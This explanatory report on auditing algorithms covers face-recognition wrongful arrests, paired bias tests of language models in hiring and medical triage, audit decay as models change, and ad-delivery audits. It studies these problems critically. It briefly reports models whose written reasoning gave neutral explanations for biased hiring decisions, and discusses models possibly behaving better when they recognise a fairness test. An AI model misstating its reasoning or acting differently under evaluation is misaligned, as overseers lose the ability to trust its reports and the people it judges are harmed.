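**Officers' conduct.** Police also steered the injured security guard towards identifying Gatlin. Michigan detectives who suspected Robert Williams of theft had no eyewitness, so they showed the security video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photographs. The detectives did not check his alibi. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

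Human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Software tends to fail on faces that people also find difficult, and people recognise faces of their own race better than others. A search also picks the most similar face from thousands or millions, so a witness may honestly mistake an innocent candidate for the offender. Under New York's rules, a match is only a lead. Police there still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

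Similar cases reached the courts and the press in 2026. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, covered a woman who spent six months in jail over a false match by police in North Dakota. According to FAS, she had never visited the state. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated an arrest in Jacksonville that cost an innocent man $45,000, and blamed both faulty use of the software and weak detective work. In November, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) explains that the ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud. Osorio says in his complaint that, under the department's own policy,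 matches were already only leads.

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Its database contained poor photographs. Staff with little training followed customers and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid had never properly tested the system's accuracy and barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Even an algorithm with the same error rate for every group would have put more non-white customers under suspicion, because the cameras scanned more of them.

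### Objections to the photographs and labels

Skin type is a crude label. Three of the six Fitzpatrick types cover people usually seen as white, leaving three for everyone else, and lighting changes how dark a face looks in a photograph. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for race, which ignores minorities within each country. Labelling mistakes usually make a gap look smaller, as they do when auditors guess applicants' race from their names. Poor labels are therefore not a good reason to dismiss the large gaps in these studies, but a small gap in a test with poor labels is weak evidence that a product treats groups equally.

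The sex labels in *Gender Shades* were binary and relied partly on appearance, so the study could not measure how well the products classified transgender people. The vendors did not say whether their software was meant to classify gender identity or biological sex.

Consent is a harder problem. Politicians expect people to reuse their official portraits, but a permissive licence does not mean that they agreed to have the portraits used to test face software. Fixing a product's failures can create a larger consent problem, because the company needs more photographs of the groups the product fails on. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse collection from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, without asking the people in them.

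Companies may also tune a product to a known test. Raji and Buolamwini did not share the parliamentary portraits with the companies, but the first study described the set well enough for a company to rebuild it. Some of the improvement in 2018 may therefore not extend to other faces. NIST makes tuning much harder by keeping its photographs secret, although this prevents outsiders from checking its labels. Vendors choose whether to take part, and NIST does not test their products on their own databases. Clearview AI, which many US police forces use, says it has collected more than 70 billion images from the internet. A department that searches those images cannot use NIST's table to find out how often it will get the wrong person.

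## Paired tests of language models

In a paired test, an auditor gives a language model the same job application twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. If the detail should make no difference, a consistent gap is evidence of bias. The auditor does not need to know which answer was right. Auditors of face recognition can count errors because they know who is in each photograph, but there is no comparable record of which applicants a language model should have recommended for an interview.

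### From matched applicants to matched prompts

Activists and researchers ran the first paired tests in the 1940s and 1950s, before the law protected civil rights, according to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022). In a housing test, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes ask about the same flat, and the organisers compare the replies. Such tests need many trained people, and no two testers are exactly alike. Researchers later switched to written applications from invented people.

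In the best-known experiment of this type, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the callback rate at about 6.5% for Black names and 3.2 percentage points higher for white names, an impact ratio of 0.67. White names therefore got about 50% more callbacks than Black names, and Black names got about a third fewer than white names, not 50% fewer as Balakrishnan states. In the later and much larger experiment by Kline and colleagues, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026).

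Paired tests are much easier to run on language models than on human recruiters. A model can evaluate thousands of applications in a day, and an auditor can submit exact copies, which a recruiter would notice.

### The procedure

Gao and colleagues followed the job experiments closely:

1. They wrote a template. The model had to act as a hiring manager, read a job posting and one applicant's education and work history, and answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview.
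2. They made two copies of each profile that differed only in the name, using lists of distinctively Black and distinctively white names.
3. They did this four times for each of 6,006 real entry-level postings in the United States, which made 24,024 pairs per model.
4. They calculated the average difference for each model and its margin of error.

The last step counts only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model and the oldest of the fourteen tested, answered yes only to the white applicant in 953 pairs and only to the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which is (√1,396)/24,024, or 0.16 points. The true gap therefore probably lies between 1.8 and 2.4 points.

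Testing many applications does not make up for using few names. If every white applicant in a test is called Greg, the auditor learns mostly how the model treats that name, and little about how it treats white applicants in general. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend several names per group for this reason.

Models can also give different answers to identical prompts, because most of them choose words partly at random. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of repeats of an identical prompt. *Instability Floors* (2026) shows why this matters for audits that report how often an answer "flips". Suppose a model approves one version of an application 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Answers to the two versions will differ in 50% of pairs. But two answers to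 the same version would differ 48% of the time for the first and 50% for the second, or 49% on average. The ten-point gap in approval therefore raises the flip rate by only one point. An auditor should also measure the flip rate for unchanged prompts and check which group the flips favour.

### Names and dialects in older models

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested résumé screening with three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare for similarity. A recruiter can use such a model to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured women's names in 11.1% of cases; in the rest, they favoured men's names or showed no clear preference. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that the models also reproduced many of the racial disparities of earlier hiring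 software.

A text can also reveal its writer's background without a name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. They asked five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to match the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

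Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found a flaw in those tweets. Online workers had written the standard versions and were told to correct punctuation, expand abbreviations and delete emoticons. Many also removed swear words, although they were told not to. In more than 10% of pairs, the original had more swear words than the standard version. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to rudeness or informality.

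The flaw makes the size of the effect doubtful, but other tests suggest that dialect matters. Harvey and colleagues generated questions in several dialects for Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and got worse answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English, especially when the questions contained typing errors. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), models showed more bias when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person wrote in it. Auditors might have expected the reverse, since developers train models to be careful about openly stated identities.

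### Results that favour women and minority applicants

Since 2024, many tests have found gaps in the opposite direction from those in the human experiments. The table shows some of Gao and colleagues' results. A positive number means the model recommended more white applicants.

| Model | Released | White rate minus Black rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
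| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected at first when training bias out of their models and later became more accurate. That may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any company trained its models.

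These gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. If a model recommended 50% of Black applicants and 47% of white applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.94.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps. The models showed little bias when given simple hiring prompts that told them not to discriminate. When the prompts also included details a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations for the biased decisions.

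Keita and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. With every model, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men. However, the versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in names and pronouns. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". When the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

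Other recent tests found no reliable gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models' yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 points between Black and white names, and the margin of error excludes gaps much larger than half a point.

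Young and Matthews tested language models on pain treatment, an area where doctors have often given minority patients less relief. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases, and none of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Ratings of pain severity were equal to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Most of the cases came from a set of 50 written by clinicians. An earlier test using the same set had found racial differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

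### Why the studies disagree

A model's bias can differ between tasks. Almost all of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women or treated the sexes alike when choosing whom to call, but the models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. One explanation is that a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, so a model may reproduce existing pay gaps even if its developer has trained it to recommend men and women equally.

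Results also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks produced their largest gaps by adding context, while Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models playing job seekers expressed the least interest as Black applicants when an advertisement contained coded exclusionary language. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. When both effects are standardised, this is about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity on the same measure, though the difference between the two is uncertain.

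Some models may behave better because they recognise a test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which asks models to distribute charitable aid, shows larger gaps when the prompt disguises the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same profile under four names and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models tied every group and, when asked the purpose of the request, described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the candidates' qualifications also varied, the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time, and hiring still showed no significant gap.

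Results can differ between models from the same company, as the two Llama models in the table show. They also depend on how the prompt signals identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the user's race with a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers compared with no signal. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation between different types of signal for users of the same race was only 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

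Adding any name to a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies, and one model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when a name was added, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white. An auditor who had compared only Black names with the nameless copy would have mistaken this for racial bias.

Finally, the auditor may make a mistake. As a check, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and at first found a gap for Black names of −0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in the subset they used were attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to −0.01.

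### Why an audit result can expire

Even an auditor who avoids all these problems describes a model only as it was on a particular day. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. Models from five companies read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations, each repeated 25 times.

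Of the four models from 2025, only a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is supposed to stay fixed, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The table shows how much some details changed the average investment, in standard deviations.

| Detail | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university instead of a lower-ranked one | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
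| Woman instead of man | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name instead of white American name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university instead of US one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured shows a change over the year (p = 0.005), but it is less clear which effects changed. The drop for French names looks large if each of the 5,400 calls per round counts as a separate observation, but those calls used only 36 names, six of them French. When Facchini treated the names as the sample, no single change was statistically significant after correction.

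The results also call for caution because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, so Facchini had to identify the models from the saved code. Each model was retested only once, after five weeks, which is too few repeats to measure ordinary variation between runs. In those five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name did not change. This is a problem for employers who rely on old audits, because it could mean that models change faster than once a year or that single audits are noisier than their margins of error suggest.

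Facchini distinguishes two ways a result can expire. In the first, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example with new safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the changes it makes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter a model's output. In the second, the provider retires the model or serves another model under its name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but the responses did not show it.

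New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. None of the providers promises more than six months' notice before retiring a model, and in the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave only three months' notice after promising six. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

The broad direction of a bias may last longer than its size. Founders from elite universities got more money in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, across every company. Education is not a protected trait, so this preference is not necessarily unfair. But the form of the bias can change. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them €30,435 more when it invested. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have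 reported an improvement.

Users of these models can save the audit's prompts, log which version answers each request, and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a change. They also need to repeat it on a regular schedule, because providers make some changes without announcing them. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when the model changes.

### Teams of models in emergency triage

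Some developers now build clinical systems in which several copies of a model discuss a patient before deciding, hoping that discussion will cancel out individual errors. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also cancels out bias.

Wang and colleagues used 120 real emergency cases from a hospital database and inserted one word into each, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a model each gave the patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each copy then read some of the other copies' decisions and revised its own, twice, before a final step combined the five answers. The researchers tested five models and four arrangements of the copies: every copy reads all the others, a ring, a chain, and a hub that exchanges answers with each of the others.

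In all 20 combinations, the Black version of the patient got more urgent care on average. Of the 60 runs, three per combination, 57 showed this gap and the other three showed none. The gaps were small, at 0.02 to 0.07 of an urgency level. For example, with Qwen3 and everyone reading everyone, the Black version got more urgent care in 23 of 360 pairs of decisions and the white version in 6. The 20 results are not independent, because they all used the same patients. The paper reports averages without significance tests.

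Yet the models would have passed a comparison of accuracy by race, because their accuracy differed by at most 0.034 of a level. Average accuracy can match even when patients are treated differently. Suppose a team puts ten white patients at level 3, when five belong at level 2 and five at level 4, so every decision is wrong by one level. With the Black versions of the same patients, the team moves one patient from each group of five to level 2. One error disappears and the other grows to two levels, so the average error is still one level. Only a comparison of matched versions reveals that two patients were treated differently.

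Discussion can also spread a rating gap from some copies of a model to all of them. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version, an average gap of 0.6. After the first exchange, the other two copies did the same, and the average gap became a full level. If only one copy had started with the gap, the majority might have corrected it. This may be why discussion widened the gap in some combinations and narrowed it in others, with no arrangement that was safe for every model.

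Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing each model separately cannot certify a team, but their data support the narrower claim that separate audits cannot predict how large the team's racial gap will be. A paired test of the individual models would have revealed the gap itself, because their answers already leaned towards more urgent care for the Black version of a patient before any discussion. For Llama, 99 changed decisions leaned that way and 11 the other. The one gap that appeared only during discussion was between male and female patients. In ten cases, medical imaging shifted towards male patients partway through, but the difference was gone by the final decision.

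Telling the final step to ignore demographics, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the five answers it combined already reflected race. Telling every copy of the model to set its stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any copy read it necessarily closed the gap, and had little effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient and let the copies discuss the case, which could also help when other details hint at race. Removing race seems sufficient when no other details hint at it and it has no bearing on treatment.

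### What a gap between matched cases means

A name can suggest income, education, citizenship or age as well as race, so a model that marks down one set of names may be reacting to class. The result is the same for the applicant, but the distinction matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem. An auditor can investigate it by using names with different class associations within each racial group, or by replacing names with another signal of race. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni network, choosing two historically Black institutions and two mostly white ones. The models still showed bias. Colleges also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank considerably when the researchers neutralised the pattern that represents race in the models' internal calculations, which they had located using unrelated texts.

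Some differences in treatment might be justified, because certain diseases are more common in some populations. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or sex. Wang and colleagues say that sex should not matter in the cases they used for their separate test of sex, but they do not say the same about race in the racial test. Even so, a higher risk of particular diseases among Black patients probably does not explain their result, since the Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent care than the white version in nearly every combination.

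Medical convention is not a reliable guide to when using race is justified. *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how a standard formula for kidney function used to multiply Black patients' results by 1.212, which made their kidneys look healthier and delayed referrals. Specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021. A paired test can show that a model's answers depend on race, but doctors need evidence about patients to decide whether they should.

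Paired tests use invented cases, but real applicants do not come in identical pairs. A model's recommendation is also only one step in a decision, and Balakrishnan points out that a manager can ignore it. The strongest reply to these objections is to test the exact system an employer or hospital uses, with its own prompt, settings and typical documents. In Young and Matthews's study, configuration mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another. Auditors can then use records of real applicants to check whether any gap carries over into actual decisions.

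Nearly all these tests begin with a blank conversation, but many chatbots now remember their users. Cha argues that a personalised system has no single behaviour to audit because its answers keep changing with what each user has told it. Tonneau and colleagues came closest to testing this. They placed earlier conversations by real Black and white users before each question and found little average difference between the groups. But a short excerpt is a weak substitute for months of use, and two people's conversations differ in far more than one detail, so the comparison is looser than a normal paired test. A developer might have the system learn from each user what that user finds harmful, but Cha warns that this could leave marginalised users with more of the work and more of the loss of privacy.

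## Tests of online platforms from outside

An auditor can send a language model two versions of an application and compare the answers, but a social media platform has no standard answer to compare. It picks posts and advertisements for each user separately, based largely on that user's past activity, so a single account reveals little about how the platform treats everyone else.

Ranking systems that favoured their owners existed before social media. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a booking system that travel agents came to use for many airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight listed, so they ordered the list to favour the company's own flights. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms* that agents and rival airlines noticed because the top flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.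 American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the regulator required booking systems to disclose their ordering criteria to anyone who asked.

### Ways to observe a platform

Internet platforms usually keep their algorithms secret, so Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing them. Researchers have since added a sixth, in which users donate records of their activity.

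| Design | What the auditor observes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The program's rules | The results also depend on data that the code does not contain |
| User survey | What people say the platform showed them | People forget or misreport, and volunteers may be unusual |
| Scraping | Pages that a script requests in bulk | No real user makes such requests |
| Automated accounts | What the platform shows to invented users | Programs behave differently from people |
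| Recruited users | What the platform shows to people who follow instructions | Tests cost more, and each person's own history can affect the results |
| Donated data | Records of what real users saw and did | Volunteers may be unusual, and the records may be incomplete |

Welfare fraud models were simple enough for journalists to run and analyze, but code review is less promising for a large platform. Reddit publishes part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what that part did.

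Scraping works well for finding out what a platform contains. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix address after another and counted 76,897 narrow film genres. That count doesn't show which viewers Netflix steers towards which genre. Donated data can help show this, but it doesn't let the auditor assign anything at random. If women's records contain fewer job advertisements than men's, advertisers may have excluded women, or the women may have spent less time on pages that carry such advertisements.

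Automated accounts let the auditor decide how each "user" behaves and so run a proper experiment. Recruited users allow this too. Sandvig and colleagues preferred them, mainly because paying people to use a website carried less legal risk than running a program to do it.

In most studies of advertising, the auditor buys advertisements and reads the delivery statistics that the platform gives to any customer, so nobody has to pose as a user.

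### How an auction divides an audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time a user has space for an ad, the platform holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

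The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The platform usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

In a simplified example that ignores ad quality, an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad aimed at everyone. If the platform predicts that 1% of viewers will click, the ad is worth $10 per 1,000 views. The platform shows the ad if that value is higher than the best rival ad's.

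| Situation | Job ad / rival, for men | Job ad / rival, for women | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictions and same competition | $10 / $8 | $10 / $8 | Everyone |
| Platform predicts that only 0.6% of women will click | $10 / $8 | $6 / $8 | Men |
| Shops compete harder to reach women | $10 / $8 | $10 / $12 | Men |
| Same competition, but a bigger budget allows a bid of $1.50 | $15 / $8 | $15 / $12 | Everyone |

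The employer asked for the same audience every time. Real auctions involve many competing advertisers and predictions about individual users, so they usually skew the audience and seldom exclude a group completely.

### Advertisements for science careers

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias*, found evidence of the third situation. They worked with a small website that placed a plain Facebook ad reading "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries. The ad targeted men and women over 18, with an initial maximum bid of $0.20 per click. It appeared about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men seeing the ad 45% more often than women.

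Price best explained why the ad reached fewer women than men. Facebook's suggested bids were higher for women, especially at the ages where the gap was large, probably because women make many household purchases and retailers compete to reach them. An advertiser with one maximum bid for everyone therefore loses more of the auctions for women. Several other explanations did not fit. Women are at least as active on Facebook as men, and women who saw the ad clicked more often (0.167% of the time, against 0.131% for men). The gap was also no larger in countries where fewer women work or go to school, although the World Bank data for this comparison were missing for more than half the countries.

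The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because Facebook may have shown the ad only to the women most likely to click. Their average would then overstate how interested other women were. Average success rates in police searches mislead for the same reason. The evidence on price doesn't depend on those averages. Lambrecht and Tucker also placed similar ads on three other platforms, and men again saw them more often.

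Reading Facebook's code would probably not have exposed the problem, because an auditor would have found a program that keeps advertisers' costs down. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to remedy the problem by running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected the ad because federal law forbids aiming a job ad at one sex.

### The effect of the advertisement itself

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of competition from the effect of the platform's predictions. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. In the first experiment, they ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% male for the most expensive.

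They then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ads' content. A bodybuilding ad was shown to more than 75% men, and a cosmetics ad to more than 90% women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When they swapped the pictures of two running ads, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed.

To test whether software was sorting the pictures, the team made some of them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image. Among all adult US users, the audience was about 58% male for ads with stereotypically masculine pictures and about 44% male for ads with feminine ones. Making the pictures invisible did not detectably change these shares. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically and predicted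 who would respond.

The same thing happened with job ads. The team advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so competition from other advertisers could not explain differences in who saw the ads. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

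Facebook reports the location of an ad's viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore built an audience from North Carolina's voter register, with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, and inferred race from where each view took place. They could not count the roughly one-tenth of views that fell outside these areas.

### Similar jobs at different employers

Facebook could still have argued that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine requirements of a job, and a platform might claim the same exception. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out that defence:

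1. Choose two employers that are hiring for nearly the same job but have different proportions of women on their staff.
2. Advertise both jobs at the same time to the same audience, with neutral pictures and text.
3. Compare the share of women among the people who saw each ad, using the same significance test as auditors of hiring records.

Suppose a platform shows ads for two driving jobs that require the same qualifications, on a day when 40% of the qualified drivers online are women. If the platform chose audiences by qualifications alone, both audiences would be about 40% female. If one were 30% female and the other 50%, qualifications could not explain the gap. An auditor can detect this gap by comparing the two audiences, without knowing what share of the qualified drivers online are women.

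The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Significant gaps on Facebook | Significant gaps on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
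| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellers) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the Instacart and Netflix ads reached larger shares of women than the Domino's and Nvidia ads, in line with the companies' existing workforces. The researchers had asked Facebook to show these ads to people likely to apply. When they asked it only to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore can't explain all of the skew.

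LinkedIn's one statistically significant gap was barely over the threshold, and even an even-handed platform would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in nine such tests. However, LinkedIn's good result is also uncertain, because its sales ads had only about 350 to 520 views each, and a test of that size would usually miss a gap of five percentage points. The usable samples were even smaller. In the runs for which the paper gives a breakdown, LinkedIn hid the locations of 31% to 43% of viewers, so the researchers could not infer those viewers' sex.

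The pairing controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart ad than a Domino's ad, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction could still be unlawful, because it gives women less chance to learn about a job they could do. This seems to describe the harm correctly, though it was unclear whether Title VII covers advertising platforms.

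### Meta's settlement and its variance system

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a US Department of Justice case alleging discriminatory advertising. Meta had already stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode, but the platform still chose which users saw each ad. The settlement required Meta to use a system that corrected the delivery of housing ads while they ran.

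Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad in the past 30 days, and users who saw more ads count for more. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of views. If the eligible audience is half male and half female but 40% of views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 10%. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. As the ad runs, the system measures the variance repeatedly and raises or lowers bids for particular users to reduce it. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

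The settlement set targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 views. Variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of these ads, and variance by estimated race had to be 10% or less for 81%. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance, but Meta paid the firm and supplied the totals it used to recalculate the figures. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data.

In 2025 Imana and colleagues identified three gaps in these terms. First, the targets count views instead of people. A system that showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance if the eligible audience were evenly split. Second, an ad with a million views counts the same as one with a thousand, so Meta could meet the targets while large campaigns remained skewed. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all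 views. Third, Meta could meet the targets by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people outside that group.

The researchers then tested the system by running the same ad with and without it. Advertisers must declare housing ads, and this declaration switches the system on, so the team declared ordinary ads for products such as hair care and golf to be about housing. They ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

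- By race, variance was above 10% in all 18 ads without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it.
- By sex, it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 ads without the system, so there was little to correct.
- Across all pairs, the system cut the number of people reached by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%.

The hair product ad normally went mostly to Black women. In four of the ad's six comparisons, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. As an alternative, the team tried splitting the advertiser's budget. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

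Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have much less effect. The hair product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% Black when labelled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when labelled as a job or credit ad. This comparison is based on one ad and three repeats, but it concerns the kind of advertising in which the 2021 study found unexplained skew.

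The test may make the system look better than it is. The researchers could not see the true eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on, which meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the estimate. Even so, it is hard to explain why very different ads reached similar audiences unless the system was working on housing ads.

### An audit of TikTok before an election

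Auditors of recommended content can't buy delivery statistics, so many use automated accounts. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks and placed them virtually in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent one day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, but a control group skipped this stage. For the next six days, each account watched whatever TikTok recommended, ten videos at a time with an hour's pause between batches.

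The researchers excluded accounts that TikTok blocked or that failed for other reasons, which left 323 usable runs out of 567. The accounts had watched 284,093 recommended videos. The researchers ran the transcripts through three language models and used the models' votes to classify whether each video was political and which party it favoured or attacked.

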